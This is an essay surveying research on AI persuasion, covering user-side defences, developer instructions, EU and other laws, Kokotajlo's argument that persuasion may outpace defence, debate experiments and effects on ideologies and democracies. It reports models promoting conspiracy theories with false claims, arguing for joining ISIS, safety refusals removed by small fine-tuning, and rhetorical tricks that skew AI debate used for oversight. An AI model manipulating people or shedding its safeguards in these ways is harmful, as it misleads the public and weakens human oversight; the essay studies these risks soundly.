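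False alarms would speed that up. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages a person receives are manipulative, and the assistant catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. About 50 of its 59 alerts will be wrong, and its user might reasonably start ignoring it. An assistant that deleted suspicious messages would be worse, because its user would never see the 50 or so honest messages it deleted by mistake.

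Wei Dai raised a deeper objection in reply to Kokotajlo's essay. To protect people in the long run, a filter must tell a correct argument from one that is merely persuasive, and nobody knows how to do that in general. A filter can check a claim about what a new railway line will cost, but it's much harder to check an argument about how much today's taxpayers owe future passengers, because there is no agreed answer to compare it with. Developers could train the filter on people's judgements of which arguments are good, but then it would learn to approve whatever persuades people.

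Wei Dai thought there were only two solutions. One is to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build AI systems that can do it reliably. The other is to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block everyone else. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run, but hoped that debates between opposing AI systems might help by exposing the flaws in each side's arguments.

The objection is less damaging to a more modest assistant, which would tell the user who is funding a message, what the message leaves out and the best reply to it. The user would then hear both sides, as a juror does. The assistant would still have to judge which omissions matter, but a mistake would usually give the user an extra weak argument rather than hide a good one.

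Whoever controls the assistant could become the most effective persuader. A company might flag its rivals' messages more readily than its own, and a government might classify criticism as manipulation. Letting users choose their assistant doesn't fully solve this, since many would choose one that protected the opinions they already had. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful could lock in its makers' biases.

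Outsiders might also attack the assistant directly. It is an AI model, so anyone with a copy could search for messages that it fails to flag. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built theirs on a freely available model, partly so that it could eventually run on the user's own computer. That would protect the user's privacy and keep the assistant independent of the company whose chatbot it monitors, but it would make the assistant easier to copy. An assistant that used several different models would be harder to fool.

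### What developers can do

A developer could make a large difference with one instruction. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and barely affected its ability to debunk them (third row of the conspiracy table). When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and in many of those it ended up arguing against it.

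When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as it was without the instruction. It selected suggestive facts and left out the context, as the anti-vaccine campaigner did. To prevent this, a developer has to judge both whether each sentence is accurate and whether the overall impression is, which raises part of Wei Dai's problem again.

GPT-5.2 did better without any special instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it complied in only 21% of conversations and mostly argued the other side, so belief fell by 14 points. The three other recent models in the table complied in 88% to 97%. Up to 89% of the claims they made for the theories were false, though the researchers had given every model permission to invent evidence. A capable model can therefore refuse to mislead people, but most developers had not achieved this.

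Tests of willingness can reveal such differences before anyone gets hurt. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake to kidnapping for ransom, and used another model to judge whether they tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, and even the relatively cautious Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion on about 30% of the most harmful topics. The test needs no human targets because it measures attempts rather than success.

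Google responded to these findings, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to persuade people on extreme topics. But Gemini 3 Pro still promoted conspiracy theories in 88% of conversations, so fixing one kind of harmful persuasion doesn't necessarily fix another. Safeguards can also be removed. GPT-4o refused 10–40% of requests about clearly harmful acts, but almost none after the researchers gave it a small amount of further training.

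Companies' formal policies are a poor guide to how their models behave. OpenAI began tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of risk in 2023. In April 2025 it dropped the category from its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its testing for severe risks, and said it would deal with persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Yet when asked to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused and Google's Gemini 3 Pro mostly complied. The two frameworks are meant for much worse harms, so this doesn't mean that either company broke its policy.

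Developers could also limit how fast and how much a chatbot writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested such limits, AI lost its lead over coached debaters. Limits would annoy people who want long answers quickly, but they might make sense for campaign chatbots, whose users haven't asked for long answers. None of these measures restricts someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

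### Laws

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban fits cases like a chatbot that tricks a depressed user into hurting themselves, but it is poorly suited to political persuasion. If a chatbot used selected facts to move a million voters by one point each, it would be hard to prove significant harm to anyone.

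Secret steering of opinion would also be hard to detect, though the field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that it achieves little. They conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

Article 50 of the AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI. This kind of disclosure may have other benefits, but it made no difference to persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. In the US, members of Congress introduced two labelling bills in 2023, but neither passed, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

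The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, come closer to what worked. Advertisers must identify political ads, name the sponsor, and explain how they chose the audience if they used personal data for targeting. The rules don't govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think they would be a better model for regulating chatbots than a simple AI label. Strict rules can also push persuasion into channels they don't cover. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU when these rules took effect, which gives campaigns a reason to look elsewhere.

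The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and to assess the risks their systems pose to elections and public debate. The experiment on X suggests that the alternative feed may come too late for many people, because switching the algorithm off didn't reverse its earlier effects. An unprofiled feed might do more for new users if platforms made it the default.

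Laws on companion chatbots mostly address dependence and self-harm. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to have procedures for users who mention suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. Neither law stops a company from making a companion favour one side of a political question.

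China's internet regulator proposed broader rules in December 2025. The draft would forbid providers of humanlike chatbots from manipulating users emotionally or obstructing them when they try to leave, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. These rules could protect people from companies' influence, but the draft also told providers to train the chatbots on data that reflects "core socialist values", which could increase the government's own influence.

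## The argument that persuasion will outrun defence

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo gave ten reasons to think that persuasion tools might improve faster than the defences against them before AI transforms the world in other ways. He listed the reasons separately, but they form one argument with six premises.

| Premise | Kokotajlo's reasons |
|---|---|
| The balance has shifted before | Past shifts, as with print and radio; signs of decline in the last decade |
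| Persuasion has much room to improve | Untried strategies; an "overhang" of unused potential |
| AI supplies what persuaders lacked | Better language models; cheap measurement of things such as ideology; faster feedback |
| Persuasion doesn't need general intelligence | Weak versions of most tools already exist; chatbots and coaches could arrive early |
| Defences gain less from the same progress | No separate reason |
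| Small gains matter | A modest improvement can have large effects |

Even if the other premises are all true, defences could still keep up. Suppose a message would move people by 10 points if they had no defences, but their defences block 20% of that, so it moves them by 8. If AI doubles the message's power to 20 points but defences improve to block 60%, it still moves them by 8. The conclusion therefore depends on defences gaining less than persuasion, which is the premise Kokotajlo argued for least.

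### Earlier shifts in the balance

Kokotajlo thought that persuasion had arguably gained on defence with the printing press, radio and the internet. Some people say that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century. He also compared persuasion and defence to weapons and armour, whose balance has swung back and forth over the centuries. That comparison is a reason to think another shift is more likely, but not a reason to think it would favour either side.

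His argument that persuasion would outrun defence relied on his impression that societies had been reasoning worse for about a decade, despite search engines and Wikipedia. Barnes is more sceptical in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Her impression is that people who worry about such declines have mostly been wrong, and she thinks social media probably hasn't increased polarisation.

One could reply that a temporary shift can still do harm. Societies may always adapt to a new medium eventually, but a few bad decades could do great damage if they coincided with the main decisions about advanced AI. A shift is therefore worth preparing for, though history is little guide to how likely it is.

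### Room to improve

Kokotajlo compared a sophisticated persuasion strategy to a complex engine, which works well only after a lot of refinement. No human can try the same strategy on thousands of similar people and adjust it each time, but an AI system could. In his hypothetical example, the system learns that certain people get flustered when it challenges them to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. It responds sympathetically and changes the subject. A week later, half of them go along with an argument for machine rights, when only 10% would have done so otherwise.

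The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier studies epistemic vigilance, people's ordinary habit of checking sources and claims before accepting them. His work gives a reason to doubt that many such tricks exist. People compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and what the speaker stands to gain. Barnes makes a related evolutionary argument. Our ancestors had much to gain from manipulating each other, and being easy to manipulate would have done them great harm, so there shouldn't be easy ways for a stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation.

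Experiments show that this vigilance can weaken persuasion but doesn't always prevent it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, people came up with more counterarguments (about half a point more on a seven-point scale) and the chatbot's effect roughly halved. But in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product even though the researchers had told them the chatbot would promote some products and had labelled the sponsored ones.

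People have to learn from each other, which limits how strict their vigilance can be, and a long list of plausible facts can get past it. People also tend to welcome arguments for what they already think. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams draws on Mercier and others to argue that people often reason to persuade others or protect their reputation, collecting reasons for the views they already hold. A persuader who supplies such reasons would probably meet little resistance.

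Barnes's evolutionary argument covers only short conversations with people the listener doesn't trust. It therefore doesn't rule out persuasion by the companion and assistant bots she describes, which could spend months winning a user's trust.

Velez and colleagues tested part of this idea in their eight-week experiment by first letting 3,160 people use the chatbot for four weeks, so that they would come to trust it. Some of them then received covert arguments against their own position on a universal basic income, but these had little effect because natural openings for them were rare. Time with a user is therefore not enough if the conversations are about unrelated subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets. A companion that chose the subject itself might be more persuasive, but users would also be more likely to notice what it was doing.

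In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, much of AI's lead over human persuaders came from writing more and faster. People can read only so much, so this advantage can't keep growing. Further large gains would probably require something like Kokotajlo's finely tuned strategies, which remain hypothetical.

### Data and feedback

Barnes calculated in 2021 that, at $20 an hour, a determined developer could collect 30 million ten-minute conversations for $100 million and ask participants for their opinion after each one. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

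Data on lasting changes of mind would cost far more. In the follow-up to the British policy experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The number of people needed to measure an effect with the same relative precision is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so measuring the later effect would take about 46 times as many people. The developer would also have to wait months for each result, so could complete only one or two rounds of improvement a year. Barnes adds that people don't always act on what they say they believe.

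A developer could instead train on immediate opinions and hope that what works best today also works best in six months. That may often be true, though the effect of an emotional appeal might fade within an hour while that of a good explanation lasts a year. Barnes also points out that persuasion doesn't have to last if people trust the persuader and come back before the effect wears off. This would suit a company with regular users much better than a campaign that gets one conversation with each voter.

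### Arriving early

Barnes thinks persuasion could come early, mainly because an AI system can learn from conversations lasting minutes or hours even if it can't plan over months. The results against champion debaters partly support her argument.

Linch still considers superhuman persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, but now thinks it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. One reason was a November 2026 assessment by the research organisation METR of how much AI is speeding up AI research. If Linch is right, there may be little or no time when AI is extremely persuasive but can't yet transform the world in other ways.

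Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require superhuman persuasion, and tools that persuade better than most professionals in text conversations already exist. But it does require people to use them. Linch observes that industries that depend on persuasion are adopting language models about as fast as other office work, and much more slowly than software engineering. Barnes expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread.

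### When small gains compound

Kokotajlo wrote that an analyzer would be a big deal if it made an organisation's messages spread at a 10% higher rate. If 1,000 people share a message and each sharer leads one other person to share it, every round adds 1,000 new sharers. If each sharer leads an average of 1.1 others to share it instead, the tenth round adds about 2,600 (1,000 × 1.1¹⁰).

Most messages die out, and a 10% improvement usually won't change that. If each sharer leads an average of 0.8 others to share a message, its total number of sharers will be five times the original number. A 10% improvement, to 0.88, raises the total to 8.3 times the original number, so the message reaches two-thirds more people before it dies out.

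The gain is smaller if attention is fixed and the message is already popular. Suppose two messages compete for the same audience and each starts with half of it. If one spreads 10% better, it will have 72% of the audience after ten rounds, about 1.4 times its original share. A message that started with 1% would grow to about 2.6%, because it has more room to expand. If both messages spread 10% better, neither gains share. Compounding therefore helps most when a message starts small and its rivals don't have the same tools.

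One person's change of opinion leads to others less reliably than one share of a post leads to more shares. Someone who comes to support a new railway line may never mention it to anyone.

### Whether defences gain less

Kokotajlo comes closest to arguing for this premise when he says that people have learned to see through old propaganda, but a tool that learns constantly from a whole population might find new methods faster than people can get used to them. This is a good point about defences that rely on experience, but a defensive AI system could also learn from millions of conversations.

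A better reason, from Barnes, is that a developer can train a system to persuade just by asking people whether it persuaded them, whereas training it to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations. For example, anyone can say whether an argument about a railway changed their mind, even if they don't know the railway's accounts well enough to judge whether the argument was sound.

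Persuaders also have more money, and few people pay for protection against persuasion. Barnes put spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020, and a small fraction of that would pay for a major research programme.

However, some defences are already effective and easy to use, and don't require experts to judge every argument. A short warning roughly halved chatbots' effect on political opinions, and a single instruction to be accurate more than halved GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories.

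A defender can also make sure that people hear both sides without knowing who is right. Better persuasion tools would then strengthen the defence too, because the other side could use them to reply. This is probably the best objection to Kokotajlo's argument, but it works only if hearing two skilled persuaders brings people closer to the truth.

Kokotajlo thought this was possible but not probable, because two decades of widespread internet use didn't seem to have had that effect. He thought people might be able to make it true in some areas by setting the rules of the debate. Stafford is more optimistic, and in *Language models are persuasive* he calls their persuasiveness "a good thing".

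### Honest evidence and a rational judge

A persuader can steer even a perfectly rational person without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but has to report the result honestly.

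Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an imperfect one that implicates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
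| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The judge knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation implicates 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty, so each is 50% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts all 60, which is still rational given the evidence available.

The judge doesn't believe anything false about the odds. Yet the prosecutor's careful choice of what to find out leads to 60 convictions, and 30 of the people sent to prison are innocent. The judge gets 70 cases right, the same number as if everyone had been acquitted without an investigation.

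A stricter standard of proof would help. In this example, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve is the initial probability of guilt divided by the probability the judge requires, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If the judge required 90%, the highest rate would fall to 33%, and only about three of the 100 defendants would be wrongly convicted. Voters often can't protect themselves this way, because they have to choose between candidates even when they are only slightly more confident in one.

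Most persuaders have more freedom than this prosecutor because they can hide unfavourable results. Tadepalli (2022) suggested in *Bayesian Persuasion?* that the model could be used to study AI. Eric Neyman replied that the model assumes a truthful expert, and that getting AI to tell the truth is the bigger challenge. The prosecutor example therefore shows how much a persuader might achieve without lying or hiding anything.

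### When competition reveals more

Suppose a defence lawyer can order further tests on the 60 implicated defendants. A test that proves two of them guilty leaves 58, of whom 28 (48%) are guilty, so the judge acquits all 58. The prosecutor can respond with a test that proves two others innocent, which brings the guilty share of the rest back to 50%. As long as any case remains uncertain, one side can gain by revealing more, so the process ends only when the judge knows who is guilty.

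*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested such situations with people in a laboratory. A single persuader mostly behaved like the prosecutor, providing imperfect evidence that the other person then followed. Two competing persuaders revealed more information in total. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) proves a similar result for sellers who compete for one customer by revealing how good their offers are. Each seller reveals more as the number of sellers grows, and would reveal everything if there were infinitely many.

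These results depend on conditions that public debates often fail to meet. The persuaders must want different things, since two construction firms that both want the railway have no reason to expose its cost. Each must have enough money to gather evidence and be unable to fake it. The audience also has to hear both sides. When a regulation is obscure, the affected companies may be the only ones who can afford to make a case.

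Persuaders can also disagree about what known facts mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a model in which people favour whichever interpretation best explains the data they already have. A false interpretation can therefore beat the true one, especially when the data are largely random. For example, if trains are late mostly by chance, the true account can't explain why March was worse than April, but a story about secret strikes might happen to fit every month. Competition doesn't solve this problem, because it pushes persuaders towards interpretations that fit the past so well that people hardly change their beliefs and so learn little from the data.

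### Experiments with opposed AIs

Researchers have tested whether debates between AI systems help people judge facts, partly because debate might help them supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar scientific and technological subjects. The table shows how often people were right before and after seeing the arguments.

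| Experiment | Two opposed AIs | One AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

People in the debate group of the second experiment started out less accurate, so they had more room to improve. Comparing final accuracy is therefore fairer than comparing improvement. Final accuracy was higher with two opposed AIs than with one, by about 10 points in the first experiment and 9 in the second. Even so, 57.6% accuracy isn't much better than guessing between two answers.

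Rahman and colleagues also found that people were right less often after hearing both sides in a debate (70% of the time) than after talking to a single AI that argued for the truth (about 84%). After talking to one that argued for the wrong answer, they were right about 37% of the time. By these figures, a single adviser is better than a debate only if it is right more than about 70% of the time.

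Truth had an advantage in the COVID-19 experiment. A single AI arguing for the right answer persuaded 75% of the people who had started with the wrong one, while a single AI arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 51% of those who had started with the right one. By contrast, GPT-4o was not clearly more persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories than when it argued for them. The results may differ because the AIs in the COVID-19 experiment had to support their arguments from reference sources.

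Rhetorical tricks can undo much of the benefit of debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. The rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it was right. Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. If both sides used the tricks, the effects might roughly cancel out.

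The rules of a debate also affect who wins. When AI debaters take turns, the second speaker has an advantage, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Carro and colleagues found that combining several people's judgements by a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier, because on panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

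An AI assistant that listened to both sides for its user might not do better than one that answered the question directly. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that could be due to chance.

Together, these experiments make it likely that better persuasion tools can help defences when the question has a checkable answer, the two sides are about equally skilled and people hear both. But most people won't sit through a debate unless they are paid to. Kokotajlo's premise is much more plausible when people talk privately with one side's chatbot, or when the question is about values and can't be settled by checking a source.

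### Persuasion by mutual benefit

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) thinks that most persuasion doesn't involve manipulation. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that really benefits them and show them the evidence. He compares a skilled persuader to a market maker in finance, who buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them to others later, and profits from the difference in price.

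His main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job had almost no formal power. Johnson learned what each senator wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as things he could trade. Senators got seats they valued more, and he got influence, even over people who disliked him. An AI system could track the wishes of far more people and find far more trades.

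A defence that looked for lies or emotional manipulation wouldn't catch such a persuader, which might use neither. Binder still thinks it could be dangerous. Each person might benefit from a deal with an AI system but prefer that the system not become powerful through many such deals. Anyone who refused would lose the benefit, and their refusal would do almost nothing to stop others from accepting.

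The shopping experiment offers a little support for his view. People whom the chatbot steered towards sponsored products valued their choices at least as much as people who chose without such persuasion, though they might have valued another product even more. Binder gives no evidence about what share of persuasion works through real benefits, and he acknowledges that Johnson also cajoled and harassed senators. His account fits deals between officials or companies better than it fits the political experiments, where people gained nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

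Competition between AI systems could give people better deals, and a user's own AI could compare the offers. But a system that has more information about people can find better trades, which attracts more people and gives it still more information about what they want. Binder therefore thinks a small early lead could grow until one system had no serious rivals.

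## What a shift towards persuasion would do to a society

If persuasion did outpace defence, the effects on a society would depend on who had the best tools and what they did with them. Nobody has observed such a shift, so the predictions rest on analogies, mathematical models and guesses. The best-supported prediction, and one of the least dramatic, is that people would hold more firmly to what they already believe.

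### Fewer ideologies, or stickier ones

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo compared ideologies to species in an ecosystem. Some thrive only in a small niche, some spread everywhere, and some slowly die out. Persuasion tools would help an ideology keep its followers and win new ones. If every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But Kokotajlo expected access to be uneven, which would quickly lead to fewer, more powerful ideologies. These might also split less often, because whoever controlled the tools could teach every follower the same thing.

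He thought the biggest ideologies would pull further ahead, since they have more money and data for building tools, and the tools improve with use. Suppose two movements compete for the same public, and either would spread about 7% better in each round if it were twice as big as the other. If one movement starts with 55% of the public, it will have 63% after ten rounds, 79% after twenty and 97% after thirty. With equally good tools, it would stay at 55%.

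This depends on size continuing to matter. In the earlier campaign-testing example, testing the first ten messages gained almost as much as testing the next 990, so a small movement with modest data might get much of the benefit. It can also rent the same AI models as everyone else. The printing press, one of Kokotajlo's own examples of an earlier shift towards persuasion, helped to divide western Christianity into more churches.

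In the comments on the essay, the researcher Sam Clarke suggested that the number of ideologies might stay about the same while each became "stickier", or harder to leave. Reasonable debate would become more difficult, and people on different sides would trust fewer of the same sources. He compared this to the Covid pandemic, when some people refused masks and vaccines partly because they didn't trust public health advice. Kokotajlo called this a good point and said perhaps he had been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies.

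People already rarely change their political loyalties. According to a figure Barnes cites, about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Persuasion tools couldn't lower that share by many percentage points, but in a closely divided country the people who switch can decide elections. If half of them stopped switching, a government that made a serious mistake would have less reason to fear losing power over it.

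Kokotajlo also thought that ideologies could become stronger without any impressive chatbots. In a comment on Barnes's essay, he imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. He supposed that in 2020 each weekly hour of content promoting an ideology moved people 2 percentile points towards it, and that AI raised this to 4. Ideologies with the new tools would then take over populations from those without them. The figures are illustrative, and he asked for research on how the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda had changed over time. Cheap censorship could matter even if AI propaganda turned out to be weak, because it would stop opposing arguments from reaching people.

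### People who use the tools on themselves

Kokotajlo expected some people to use persuasion tools on themselves. He gave Clarke a deliberately silly example in which a group programs a tool to make people want as many paperclips as possible. The group's members try it as a joke, but it convinces them, and they keep using it so that they never change their minds. Many people might do the same with their religion or politics. Kokotajlo thought that even an effect of a few percentage points would matter a great deal. Everyone is wrong about something, so anyone who used the tools this way would also make some of their mistaken beliefs permanent.

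The prediction that people may use AI to reinforce their own beliefs is more plausible than most of the others because these users seek out the AI themselves. Campaigns struggle to get one voter in fifty to reply to a text, but someone who wants to strengthen their faith might open an app every morning. In experiments, flattering chatbots have made people's attitudes more extreme, though those experiments were short. *a sketch of ai driven epistemic lock in*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests that ideological silos could form even without a deliberate decision, simply because people rely on AI systems that share their beliefs.

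An AI preacher that someone has set up to keep themselves faithful never has to express a doubt. A weekly prayer meeting also strengthens people's faith, and few would call it a threat to society, but the people who attend have doubts and quarrels of their own, and some eventually leave.

Children don't choose what their parents use to teach them. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes suggests that personalised AI tutors could make parents better at passing on their views, which many parents would like. She reports that in 2016 about 40% of Americans would have been upset if their child married someone from the other party, and about 25% of Britons would have been unhappy.

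A small increase in the share of children who adopt their parents' creed has a large effect over generations. If 70% of believers' children keep the creed in each generation, 34% of the original believers' great-grandchildren will hold it. If tutors raised the rate to 95%, that share would be 86%.

At present, whether an ideology survives depends partly on whether its claims are true and partly on luck. Barnes thinks highly persuasive AI would reduce the influence of both and favour ideologies that include instructions to recruit others and never leave. Fear would make the problem worse, because parents have a good reason to keep their children away from anything that doesn't match the family's beliefs if outsiders have persuasive AI. In the extreme case, communities become completely isolated and can no longer reason or cooperate with each other.

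This would happen only if AI tutors were much better at instilling beliefs than families and schools already are. In Barnes's central scenario, after ten years they are only slightly better at indoctrination than ordinary teachers, mainly because they teach one child at a time and replace teachers who dissent. Isolation also has drawbacks, since people need jobs, customers and somebody to marry. Parents who dislike a child's choice of husband won't necessarily keep the child away from half the country.

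### Power for those who own the models

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. First, large companies, rich campaigns and governments could get the best systems and replace their human persuaders with them. Second, even if everybody had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

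Suppose supporters and opponents of a new railway line pay the same price to use the same chatbot. Its owner wants the railway built, so the chatbot writes the strongest case it can for supporters but only a mediocre one for opponents. The owner has then influenced the result, and the opponents might not notice because they don't see how well the chatbot argues for the other side.

AI companies had made little use of this power by late 2026, at least openly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots almost never refused to argue for the position they were given. But GPT-5.2 mostly argued against conspiracy theories when researchers asked it to promote them, so a company can make a model argue well for some conclusions and not for others. Few people would object in that case, but they might if the subject were a law regulating AI companies.

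Competition limits this power. Opponents of the railway could switch to another company's chatbot or run a freely available model themselves, and further training has made a small free model as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o. The power of the best models' owners therefore depends on how far those models stay ahead of the free ones and on whether the owners want the same things. They might want the same AI regulation, though they probably don't agree about railways.

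Barnes thinks it also matters whether people adopt truthful assistants before persuasive systems become widespread. If they do, the assistants could protect them. Otherwise, the owners of the persuasive systems might be able to take over any later effort to define what counts as truthful.

Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. They paid their professional canvassers £140 an hour, which few local campaigns could afford. Barnes thinks populist views in the United States have lacked skilled advocates because journalists, academics and other professionals lean to the left of the public, and that AI could supply some of the missing writing.

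AI makes it easier to produce arguments but not to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, and a rich campaign can buy more exposure. Small groups will probably gain most where someone has to consider their arguments, such as at a planning inquiry. A village group with a good chatbot could submit an objection as thorough as a railway company's application, and the inspector would have to read both.

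### Autocracies and democracies

Kokotajlo thought that democracies might be at a major disadvantage to totalitarian states, partly because other divisive tactics would probably improve along with persuasion tools. One such tactic is the "scissor statement", a claim that starts fights because it seems obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. A foreign government could spread such statements more easily in a country with a free press than in one with heavy censorship.

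Autocracies can also experiment on their citizens more freely. Testing whether a message changes people's minds for years is expensive, but a government that runs the schools and monitors the internet could do it routinely. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, such governments run multi-year studies to see which AI tutors produce the most loyal adults, judged by whether they join protests or criticise the party. Material that could be used for automated propaganda already exists. Barnes cites estimates that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the total.

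However, people in an autocracy have good reasons to lie about what they believe. A system that learns from their answers may get better at getting people to give obedient answers without changing anyone's mind. Barnes allows for something like this in her optimistic scenario, where people repeat the official line in public and privately ignore it.

Successful persuasion could also harm the government that uses it. Barnes mentions Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists. If officials sincerely believe the propaganda, nobody will tell the leader that the harvest is failing. Democracies may be easier to divide, but elections and a free press give them a better chance of discovering their mistakes. It is unclear whether democracies or authoritarian governments would fare worse, and Kokotajlo offered the comparison only as a "maybe".

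### Leaders who prefer a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models polarisation as something leaders might choose, whereas researchers usually treat it as a by-product of factors such as inequality or the media. The paper uses polarisation to mean only how evenly opinion is divided, so it is highest when half the public supports a policy and half opposes it.

Each period of the model has three steps:

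1. Circumstances determine which of two policies the leader wants, such as building the railway or cancelling it.
2. The leader can pay to change how many people support each policy. Moving twice as many people costs more than twice as much.
3. The majority gets its way. If opinion is exactly even, the leader chooses.

The next period starts with opinion where the leader left it, but the leader may now want the other policy.

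For example, suppose moving opinion by 10 points costs 100 and moving it by 20 costs 400 (the cost is the square of the number of points), and getting the right policy is worth 400. This year the leader wants the railway, and 60% of the public already supports it. But there is a 50% chance that next year the leader will want to cancel it and will have to pay 100 to bring support down to 50%, so the expected cost of doing nothing now is 50. If the leader instead pays 11 this year to reduce support to about 57%, next year's expected cost falls to 22. The total is then 33, so the leader saves money by weakening support for the policy they are carrying out.

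Kunievsky proves that a single leader who can always stay in power will either leave opinion alone or move it towards an even split. An evenly divided public is a form of insurance for the leader, because swinging the majority either way costs little. Cheaper persuasion makes leaders willing to try to change opinion even when more people oppose them. In the paper's example, a leader in their last year who faces 75% opposition would have to spend 625 on persuasion to get a policy worth 400, and would give up. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the leader would spend 156 and get the policy.

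Cheaper persuasion may not always lead a leader to shift opinion further. Kunievsky's proof that it does holds the future value of a divided public fixed, but that value should fall if changing people's minds later will also be cheap. In the two-year example, these two effects cancel out, and the leader lowers support to 57% whatever persuasion costs. In his numerical solutions over a longer period, however, opinion moves faster towards an even split when persuasion is cheaper.

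The result changes if a rival who always wants the opposite policy will take over next year. With support at 60%, the rival can easily overturn the railway. If the leader spends 100 to raise support to 70%, the rival would have to spend 400 to gain 400, and so leaves opinion alone. The railway then survives, and there is a 50% chance that the leader will still want it, so protecting it is worth 200 on average. That is more than the 100 spent, so the leader does better by making the public more united.

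Cheap persuasion can remove this reason for unity. At a quarter of the price, the leader would have to raise support to 90% to deter the rival, which would cost 225 and no longer be worthwhile. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions, rivals may preserve broad agreement when persuasion is expensive, but they push opinion towards an even split when persuasion is cheap enough. At prices in between, the result depends on where opinion starts and how predictable the leaders' future aims are.

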